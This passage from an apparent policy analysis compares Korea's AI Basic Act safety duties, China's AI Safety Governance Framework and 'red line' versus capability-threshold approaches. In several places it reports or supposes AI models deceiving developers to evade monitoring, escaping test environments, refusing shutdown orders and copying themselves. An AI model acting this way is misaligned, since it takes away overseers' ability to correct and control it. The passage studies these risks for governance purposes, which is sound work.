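Park also places Article 32 in line with the Bletchley and Seoul Declarations and says it draws "partial inspiration" from California's SB 1047. The declarations can explain the concern with frontier AI, but neither includes a compute threshold. SB 1047 is a more plausible source for the threshold. There was time to borrow from the bill, since Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a Korean parliamentary committee merged 19 AI bills into one that November. Park took part in the Korean debate and is a better witness than most, but supports the claim by citing only SB 1047 itself, not any Korean document.

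If Korean drafters did use SB 1047, they left out its strongest part, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was close to a legal version of a promise to halt, and California's legislators dropped it from the later act.

Article 32 is a "combination" in Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, with a structure that resembles the EU's, a numerical threshold that matches the American one, and a Korean description of serious risk. The ministry said it took the threshold from other lawmakers, which is strong evidence of borrowing. Developers probably influenced the Act only indirectly, if at all.

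### What Korean researchers knew about developers' frameworks

Researchers at Korean state institutes were familiar with developers' ideas before the Act passed. In *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, 정 (2024), who worked at ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, compared Korean and foreign experts' opinions on what companies should do to make very advanced AI safe. The survey had 30 compulsory and 20 optional questions about company practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities, pausing the training of dangerous models, scaling up gradually and registering large training runs in advance.

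A note in the survey also describes how such practices might become law. Companies would try out various practices, the best would emerge, governments would include them in guidelines and standards, and legislators would finally write them into statutes. The note is the author's view, not ETRI's, but it shows that at least one state researcher expected legislators to adopt ideas from companies. A few months later, parliament passed an Act without dangerous-capability tests or pauses.

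Legislators may never have seen the survey, or may have thought it too early to turn these practices into law. They may also have been reluctant to slow the industry. In September 2026, Seoul Shinmun reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said Korea could not risk slowing down and should concentrate on developing AI responsibly. His remark is only weak evidence of legislators' reasons, because he made it almost two years after the vote and the article was mainly about high-impact AI.

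#### The safety institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute is the most likely place for developers' ideas to enter the rules. According to 유, 노 and colleagues, the government made its plan for the institute official at the Seoul summit. The institute opened inside ETRI on 27 November 2024, the day after the parliamentary committee merged the AI bills. Article 12 of the Act covers the institute, and in January 2025 the ministry assigned it the guideline on Article 32.

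Some of the safety institute's staff had previously studied companies' frameworks. 장, 노 and colleagues examined major companies' safety frameworks and dedicated safety teams for the Software Policy & Research Institute, a Korean think tank. Two of them, Noh Jae-won and Cho Ji-yeon, later appear as researchers at the safety institute in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper on the concept of AI safety. They could have carried ideas from the frameworks into the guideline, but their change of employer doesn't prove that they worked on it.

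The institute's work is closer to the developers' approach than the Act is. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* says the institute uses "global discussions" to identify risks that need management at national level. Its examples are models that could help people develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get round human oversight. Ministers in Seoul had named the same two dangers in very similar words in May 2024. The institute therefore probably took its list from a diplomatic text, which contained a phrase from METR.

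The guideline came out on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* summarises it as covering:

- which systems and companies have duties under Article 32;
- how to identify, evaluate and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks;
- continuous monitoring;
- responses to accidents, including reports outside the company;
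- how to submit results to the ministry.

The summary doesn't mention capability thresholds or a point at which a company should stop, but it is short and may have left them out. Park calls the guideline's requirements "rigorous" but complains that they are broad and ambiguous. The law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* mentions good practices for red-teaming, which companies had promised the White House in 2023. The guideline is not binding, so any threshold in it would only be advice.

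#### Later routes through Europe

In July 2026 the institute published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers only the models with the greatest risks. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) says the guide should help Korean companies in the European market and help align the Basic Act with international norms. The guide, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, is by 최, 송 and colleagues in the institute's policy office, but it states that its interpretations are not an official position.

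Anthropic claims that the principles behind policies like its own helped inform the European code. If so, Korean officials who use the guide to revise the Act could adopt developers' ideas without reading a developer's framework. The guide appeared too late to influence the original Act or decree.

The institute's concerns are much broader than overseeing a few very large models. In an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said he wanted protection that ordinary people would notice, including somewhere to discuss new worries about AI (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

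### How the draft notice counts computation

Article 32 also requires the minister to publish detailed methods for carrying out the duties, in a notice that would bind companies. BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) dates the first drafts of the subordinate notices and guidelines to 17 September 2025. The notice on Article 32 was still a draft in late August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect.

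On 24 August, BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, sent the ministry its objections. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, which had signed the Seoul commitments, and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company had signed them.

BSA quotes the draft's rule for computation, which counts all training-related operations, including data preparation and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little more for a particular use). Companies may leave out computation that did not "substantially contribute" to improving performance. A company that turns someone else's model into a covered one through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties in Article 32. BSA complains that the draft defines neither phrase.

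A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

Imagine that a company called Aram trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

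6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Aram's model is below the Korean compute threshold, so Aram has no duties under Article 32. Another company, Borim, then trains the model further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If Borim's changes are "substantial" and the model meets the other two criteria, Borim alone has all the duties.

A small correction could reverse the result. If 3 × 10^24 FLOP had gone into a failed run that did nothing for performance, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25 and neither company would have duties. Baker Botts lists three measurement methods that the guideline accepts: theoretical estimates like this one, statistical estimates and hardware logs. These methods might well give different answers near the threshold.

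#### Who should bear the duties

BSA argues that Borim would face an impossible task, because it would have to assess risks from the model's whole life, including Aram's training, without access to Aram's data, design choices or test results. BSA wants Borim to answer only for the risks that its own changes create. CCIA (2025), another technology trade association, had already asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that put it to use.

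They have a point about Borim's access to information, but if Borim answered only for its own changes, as BSA proposes, and Aram remained exempt, nobody would have to assess dangers that came from the original training. A better rule would require Borim to test the finished model, which it can do, and Aram to hand over what it knows.

BSA also worries about companies that routinely fine-tune models, but few of them would cross the threshold by accident. Borim would need about 12.5 trillion extra tokens to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a model of that size. A company that fine-tuned Aram's model on a billion tokens would add only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the remaining gap. A clear definition would still help, but the problem mainly concerns large companies and models that are already very close to the threshold.

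BSA's objection to the word "system" is stronger. A model is the underlying technology, and a system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. One language model may be part of hundreds of systems, such as chatbots and translation apps. The Korean rules refer to AI systems, but the training computation they measure is a property of the model. Attaching the duties to models would avoid treating every app built on a large model as a separate high-performance AI system.

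### Reporting accidents

Under the draft notice, a company must report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning about it. It must describe its immediate response within seven days of that first report. Within 15 days of the first report, it must also explain the cause, the damage, what it has done about any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repetition.

BSA considers this too fast and cites the EU and California. *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026) describes New York's rules, which are another useful comparison.

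| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| South Korea, draft notice | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 days for a possible death and 2 days for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for a serious accident, especially when the first report only has to give notice of it. California uses the same limit for the most urgent cases. The Korean draft is harder to justify because it applies the limit to a much wider range of events.

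The draft defines an accident as a failure or similar event in which a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights becomes real, or in which public safety is seriously harmed. Basic rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, equality, property and the choice of occupation. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, it might have harmed the applicant's rights, and the developer might have to report it within a day. BSA warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks, so that fewer events would count as risks becoming real. It suggests limiting reports to deaths, serious injuries and major damage to property. This would prevent trivial reports but would also exclude near misses, such as a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. California's law covers some near misses, including cases where a model deceives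 its developer to avoid monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely.

The draft is also unclear about when the time limit starts. A company may suspect an accident on Monday, have good reason to believe it happened by Wednesday and confirm it a week later. BSA wants the duty to begin only once the company confirms the accident, which would reward companies that investigate slowly. It would be fairer to everyone else to start the time limit when the company has good reason to believe an accident has happened.

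### Computation as a measure of danger

The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to find improvements to the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether training computation is still the right test. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had finished, arguing that companies would otherwise build reporting systems for rules that might soon change. But Article 32 was already in force, and postponing the notice would also prolong the uncertainty that BSA complains about.

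Park's main objection to the threshold is that it counts only training computation, although models now gain much of their ability from computation at the time of use. A reasoning model that works on a problem for longer can outperform a larger model that answers at once. Aram's model might become considerably more dangerous if users let it think for an hour, but its training total would still be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

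The ministry can fairly reply that the decree doesn't rely on computation alone, since a system must also pass tests for state-of-the-art technology and serious risk. Those tests can exempt a large model that is harmless, but a dangerous model that falls below the computation threshold is still left out. The ministry's other reason, consistency with foreign rules, helps companies that sell in several countries but doesn't do much to identify dangerous models.

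Computation was still the practical choice at first, because the Korean safety institute was one month old when parliament passed the Act, and a threshold that depended on its tests would have been hard to apply. The institute now evaluates advanced models, so officials could keep 10^26 FLOP as the automatic trigger and also apply Article 32 to any model, whatever its size, that the institute finds able to give substantial help with a biological weapon.

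## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

South Korea put its safety duties into a statute, but China's most detailed official text on the same dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary guidance. Like AI developers' frameworks, it covers weapons misuse and loss of human control. It grades risks largely by how people use a system, and its first two versions contain no capability threshold or promise to halt. One passage closely follows an American presidential order, but the grading system and much else come from older Chinese sources.

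### Three versions in three years

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each came out during the annual cybersecurity week of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

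The CAC guided the work on versions 2.0 and 3.0 but divided the drafting among several organisations. The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) brought together research institutes and companies for version 2.0, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the contributors.

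*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes version 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has not rushed to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. It calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage from research to everyday use, but there are no fines for ignoring them.

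TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the same basic structure and concentrates on AI agents. Its preface describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". The English edition has four pages on grading risks and 14 on managing agents.

### Three dangers and their countermeasures

The AI Safety Governance Framework pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and with wider measures for government and industry. To reduce the risk that AI helps an amateur make a chemical weapon, for example, TC260 recommends in version 1.0 that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, cut functions that people might abuse, and trace what customers use a system for. These recommendations apply whatever the model can do. A company with a frontier safety framework would first test whether the model gives a novice substantial help, and add its strongest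 safeguards only if it does. The Chinese approach doesn't depend on a difficult test, but it doesn't single out the models that need the most protection.

| Danger | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | A countermeasure in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI may let non-experts make weapons | Adds an explanation of how models come to hold the knowledge | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
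| Loss of human control | The last of three "ethical risks" | A governing principle, and first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI | Human control at critical stages, with emergency stops |
| Misuse of open models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Adds that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Assess how flaws spread |

On weapons, version 2.0 explains that broad training data may include basic nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge, and that extremists could exploit it through models connected to search tools. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably takes in such knowledge, but the translation in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, says only that datasets "may" include it. The advice to exclude sensitive weapons data is almost word for word the same as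 in version 1.0. The new explanation makes that advice less convincing, because removing obviously sensitive texts won't remove the danger if ordinary chemistry texts contain part of the knowledge.

Loss of control gained the most prominence across the framework's versions. Version 1.0 grouped it with discrimination and changing views on employment as an ethical risk, describing it as the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power. The countermeasures for ethical risks were to filter data and outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in government and vital infrastructure with emergency controls. Neither would do much about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, called version 2.0's new emphasis on human control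 a "major leap". In version 3.0, TC260 warned that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), has no established definition for AI in the Chinese literature, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In ordinary use, it can mean that a thing stops working as people intend, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Version 2.0 of the framework also uses "loss of control" for weapons knowledge that spreads too widely. In early 2026, CNCERT warned that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails, a much more ordinary problem than an AI takeover.

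The framework's weakest match between a risk and its countermeasure concerns open models, which anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer welcomed version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from these models, but found the countermeasure unsatisfying. It targets hidden flaws, so it wouldn't stop a criminal from retraining a sound model to write malicious code. Chinese officials have reasons to restrict open models lightly, because the country's leading developers publish theirs. Open models can also help defenders. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful. It also reports that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, had escaped a test environment at the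 UK's AI Security Institute.

### Grading by intelligence, use and scale

Risk grading is the Chinese practice of sorting AI systems into levels of risk by stated factors, with controls to match. Version 1.0 only sketched it. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) pointed out that the drafters sorted risks by type without setting requirements for each level, as the EU's AI Act does. In version 2.0, they introduced five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

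- level of intelligence, or how capable the system is;
- nature of application, or what people use it for;
- scale of application, or how widely they use it.

Sector regulators, such as those for health or transport, are meant to adapt the scheme. Until they do, any worked example involves guesswork. Both systems in this example are invented, and their grades are only plausible.

| | Hospital system | Laboratory model |
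|---|---|---|
| What it does | Decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first | Answers questions from 20 vetted chemists on an isolated network |
| Level of intelligence | Low | Very high |
| Nature of application | Decisions about life and death | Research by trained staff |
| Scale of application | 3,000 hospitals | One laboratory |
| Plausible risk grade | Major | Moderate or considerable |
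| Could it help a novice make a nerve agent? | No | Yes, according to tests |
| Has it reached a capability threshold for chemical weapons? | No | Yes |

The hospital system gets a higher grade than the laboratory model because a small error repeated in 3,000 hospitals could kill many people, while the laboratory model has few users. A capability threshold for chemical weapons applies to the laboratory model but not to the hospital system.

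The difference matters most when a model's circumstances change. If a thief copies the laboratory model and puts it online, the number of users rises from 20 to anyone with suitable hardware. The risk grade should then rise sharply, but the model can't be recalled. A developer that had applied a capability threshold would have strengthened its security before the theft. A sector regulator could get a similar result by giving the top grade to any system that can help make weapons, whatever its scale. The "level of intelligence" factor leaves room for that, but it is a general measure, and a very intelligent system may have no dangerous knowledge.

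According to a commentary published on the Korean news site OhmyNews after version 3.0 came out, Americans focus on how powerful a model is, Koreans on where people use it, and the Chinese on what it does. This description of the Chinese approach fits the agent rules in version 3.0 well, but the grading factors draw on all three considerations.

### The six elements, in Chinese and in English

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of China's framework partly match some of the six elements of a frontier safety framework, but they lack the elements that link a dangerous capability to a decision.

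| Element | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, with registration proposed for systems above an unstated computing and reasoning threshold or in certain industries |
| Thresholds | Five risk grades in version 2.0; no capability thresholds |
| Testing | Regular safety tests with written reports, but no dangerous ability that they must measure |
| Safeguards | Controls should match the risk grade, with details left to others |
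| Halt promise | None; emergency stops for running systems |
| Publication and outside checks | Developers disclose capabilities and risks, and providers report incidents to the authorities; no duty to publish a safety policy |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) identifies similar gaps. It recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain frontier safety policies and test for catastrophic risks. China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the paper suggests that capability thresholds would fit the first two stages. Adding thresholds there would be a clear case of localisation in Acharya's sense, but so far only researchers have proposed it.

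TC260 and American developers both fear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global consensus in this, but the two sides may not agree on what to do about these dangers, since someone can accept that all three are dangers and still reject thresholds.

TC260 publishes its own English text, which makes comparison easier but can mislead. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". TC260 chose "safety" for the title, as AI developers would, whereas Mark, a lawyer, translated the same title with "security". The contents list of version 3.0 translates 应对措施 (*yingdui cuoshi*) literally as "countermeasures" in one heading, but as "safeguards" in the next three. Developers' frameworks often use "safeguards", but here the translator was only varying the wording. The same list translates a single Chinese term for one group of risks as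 both "secondary" and "derivative".

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Version 2.0 of the framework recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker cuts off a system when something goes wrong, and one-click control presumably lets a person do the same by hand. Sheehan and Singer present both as countermeasures to loss of control.

Circuit breakers are useful in some emergencies. If an AI agent at a power company started shutting down substations without being asked to, a circuit breaker could cut off its access within seconds. A developer's promise not to release dangerous models would not help by then, because the model would already be in use.

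But a promise to halt applies before a model has caused any harm, while a circuit breaker depends on someone noticing that a running system has gone wrong. In a case of weapons misuse, people may never notice, because the model is working normally and giving a helpful answer to the wrong person, and switching it off afterwards doesn't take back the answer.

The trigger is also vague. Stock exchanges, which use the same term, suspend trading when prices fall by a percentage fixed in advance. "Extreme situations" sets no such figure for companies and doesn't specify who must act. Developers of open models also can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. Even where a switch exists, it works only if the model doesn't resist it. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 itself deals with reported cases of models that refused orders to shut down.

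The CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI of August 2023 contain something closer to a halt rule, though it serves a different purpose. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement is stronger than any developer's promise because the company can't waive it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. The measures don't mention helping a novice make a pathogen as a reason for failure, and they don't cover models that a company builds only for its own use. The CAC could create a Chinese version of the halt promise by adding a test for dangerous abilities to this assessment.

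### From guidance to standards and law

TC260 can turn its own guidance into technical standards, and Sheehan and Singer expected this to happen much faster in China than in the United States. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October, some of those standards, covering labels for AI-generated content, had taken effect.

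In April 2025, the Chinese authorities issued a recommended national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025. It covers 31 kinds of risk in areas such as harmful content, discrimination and reliability, and sets numerical pass marks. Zhang and colleagues take these as a sign that regulators are willing to impose capability-based safety standards. That seems optimistic, because a pass mark for acceptable answers sets a minimum level of good behaviour and doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. The standard does show that Chinese officials are comfortable setting numerical thresholds when they have tests they trust.

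Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI applications. It is unclear how far that work had got by late 2026. The appendix on grading in version 3.0 is still titled "grading principles", which suggests that the detailed method was unfinished or in another document. OhmyNews describes a plan with five levels and separate rules for each industry, much as in 2025.

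Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the standards committee TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety, known as WG9. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) says that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in Shanghai in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. Agents were one of the committee's six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

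Agents may also get binding rules first. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. China has since begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, told The Standard that it would be the first in the world. "Circuit breakers" might well become compulsory through this safety standard, but capability thresholds would need a separate decision.

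China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, a month after version 2.0, and added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. This is the highest legal rank any of these ideas has reached, but the amendment created no new duties for AI developers, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal. TC260's September 2025 practice guidelines on AI emergencies are more detailed but voluntary. They set out ten types of incident and four degrees of severity for grading an incident after it has begun.

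### Domestic readers first

Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework's main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They point out that it has already led to domestic standards and that the CAC released version 2.0 at a thoroughly domestic event. China presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly the following week. However, the framework has an official English edition and a stated aim of carrying out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which might suggest that China wrote it for foreigners.

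The argument is persuasive, and it matters for the question of borrowing. A text written to impress foreigners could repeat their vocabulary without anyone meaning to act on it. But if Chinese officials are supposed to use the text, the foreign ideas in it had to make sense to them.

Version 3.0 appeared shortly before Xi's meeting with President Trump, and the next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that China was committed to "the bottom line of security". All three versions came out in the same week of September, so the meeting doesn't explain its release date.

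### An American source for the weapons passage

The best evidence of foreign borrowing is a passage in version 1.0. According to TC260, misuse of AI could seriously endanger national, economic and public health security, for example by making it much easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons of mass destruction. The committee also mentions cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets" that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities.

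President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models in nearly the same way as the TC260 passage. It named the same three kinds of security in the same sequence. It then gave the examples of helping "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of enabling cyberattacks against "a wide range of potential targets" through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A translator could have borrowed the English verbs from the executive order, but is unlikely to have rearranged the argument to match it. The executive order had been public for ten months when TC260 published its text. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the passage is close to copying, even though TC260 doesn't name the source.

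TC260 replaced radiological weapons with missiles, probably because Chinese arms-control policy usually groups missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It kept the order's description of the danger, moving it into a general list of risks, but left out the requirement that developers of such models report to the government. TC260's proposal to register systems above "a certain threshold" may derive from that requirement, but this is only a guess because the threshold is not specified.

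So the framework borrowed from a government. AI developers were at most an indirect source, because three months before the order several had promised the White House that they would test their models for weapons risks.

### Scientists with foreign connections

Chinese experts also knew the developers' approach directly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) called on AI companies to commit in advance to particular safety measures if they found particular dangerous capabilities. Three Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, co-wrote the paper, and an institute at Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation. Version 1.0 of the framework, published four months after the paper, contains no such proposal.

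*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how such people gained influence. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Invitations to the Bletchley summit and similar events made the subject respectable in China. In February 2025, the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Besides Yao and Xue, its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

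The network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It doesn't test models itself, although some members do. Singer and colleagues see the network as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty and take a local form in each.

CnAISDA does less to explain the framework. It didn't exist when TC260 wrote version 1.0, though it could have influenced version 2.0. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons misuse at a CnAISDA meeting in July 2025. But several of CnAISDA's members belong to the industry ministry, while the framework comes from organisations under the CAC. Geopolitechs even expected a planned world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. The network probably helped make extreme risks a normal subject for officials, but there is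 no comparable evidence that it supplied any of the framework's text.

Other state researchers openly say they learn from abroad. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, says it drew widely on international experience and industry practice for its 2024 report on AI risk governance. Zhang and colleagues note that a later CAICT report refers to major AI developers' risk frameworks. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that version 2.0 moved China closer to international norms. In Jiang's article, he illustrated this by comparing China with the United States and the EU on the labelling of AI-generated content, but didn't mention companies' thresholds.

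### Older Chinese ingredients

Content control is the framework's oldest domestic element. Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and expect it to remain so. The risks in version 1.0 include threats to "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already interests them. No American developer's framework treats these as reasons to hold back a model. Disputes with the United States also influenced the framework. Since version 1.0, TC260 has listed foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk of AI itself.

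The grading system also has clear domestic precedents. China's Data Security Law of 2021 provides for grading data by its importance and by the damage that a leak would do. An older scheme for protecting computer networks ranks systems on five levels, the same number that TC260 chose for AI risks. Five is a common number, but the drafters worked in the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and would have known both schemes well, so they didn't need a foreign model for this part.

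Party doctrine supplied much of the reasoning. "Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) is Xi's phrase for preparing for the worst case. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, starts from this idea, imagines an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and spare capacity for failures. He presents the thresholds (阈值) as an application of party doctrine, so the word alone is not evidence that he borrowed the concept from an AI company. Wang Yingchun used the same language when he said version 2.0 was meant to hold the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Chinese texts that use the term "red lines" draw on related ideas.

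Doctrine doesn't settle how much weight an official gives to each danger. Hong counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important changes in version 2.0. But a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near future. A year later, events had made that judgement harder to defend, and on 1 September 2026 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

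Xue Lan's career shows why foreign and domestic sources are hard to separate completely. He signed the 2024 appeal for commitments by AI companies and helps lead CnAISDA. He also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and co-wrote an influential Chinese article on matching types of AI risk to regulatory tools, which Zhang and colleagues regard as an intellectual foundation of graded regulation. Acharya expects foreign ideas to be adopted when respected insiders argue for them. Xue is such an insider, but the idea of his that officials have used most is the domestic one of matching regulatory tools to types of risk.

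## "Red lines" and "capability thresholds" as rival vocabularies

Scientists, campaigners and some Chinese officials speak of "red lines" for AI, while AI developers speak of capability thresholds. A red line is an outcome, behaviour or use of AI that must never occur, whatever the benefit, and it applies to everyone. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold may continue once its safeguards match the danger. Chemicals law has both kinds of rule. It bans everyone from using nerve gas but allows a factory to handle toxic ingredients if it has the right equipment.

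"Red line" came to AI from diplomacy and older Chinese policy, and "capability threshold" came from the companies' frameworks. Since 2024 Chinese researchers have been combining the two, so a Chinese text about red lines may contain a developer's idea under another name.

### Self-replication under each rule

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a red line under which, unless people explicitly approved and helped, no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself", according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*. Anthropic had already addressed much the same danger with a capability threshold. Its 2023 policy listed five sample tasks and set the threshold at completing half of them.

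Suppose a new model passes three of the five tasks. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause until stronger safeguards were ready and then continue with the same model. Under the red line, if the tests show that the model can copy itself, the developer would have to train the ability away or give up the model, regardless of safeguards. The same would apply to every other developer with a similar model.

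| | Red line | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What must be measured | Whether the system can copy itself without people's approval and help | How many of the sample tasks the model completes |
| Who decides | An authority that all states accept, which doesn't yet exist | The developer, under its own policy |
| What follows | Nobody may build or use the system | The developer pauses until its safeguards are ready |
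| How work can resume | The system must lose the ability | The model may keep the ability, behind stronger safeguards |

In the Beijing wording of the red line, "able" could refer either to the model's skill or to what the model can do in its surroundings. Copying files is an elementary computer task, so a good coding model could probably copy itself from a server where it can reach its own weights, but not from one where it cannot. If "able" refers to skill, the red line could ban many useful coding models. If it refers to the model in its surroundings, a developer could comply by securing the server, and the red line would then work much like a threshold.

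### Red lines and bottom lines in Chinese policy

The Chinese term 红线 (*hongxian*, "red line") was common in official language long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2007 Premier Wen Jiabao told the national legislature that China must not let its farmland fall below the red line of 1.8 billion mu, about 120 million hectares. The 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law provides for "ecological protection red lines" around sensitive areas.

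In August 2020 regulators introduced "three red lines" for property developers, each a limit on a debt or cash ratio. They sorted developers into four colours by how many limits each broke. A green developer could increase its interest-bearing debt by up to 15 per cent a year, and a red developer could not increase it at all.

A Chinese red line can therefore be a number with graded consequences, similar in form to a company's capability levels. Officials who call a measurable limit on AI a "red line" need not have borrowed the idea from anyone. The older usage also gives Chinese researchers a familiar term for a foreign concept, which, according to Acharya's theory, makes the concept easier to localise.

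底线 (*dixian*, "bottom line") means the minimum that someone must hold on to. Officials often use it alongside "red line", but they use "red line" to warn people not to go further and "bottom line" to commit themselves to protecting something, such as national security.

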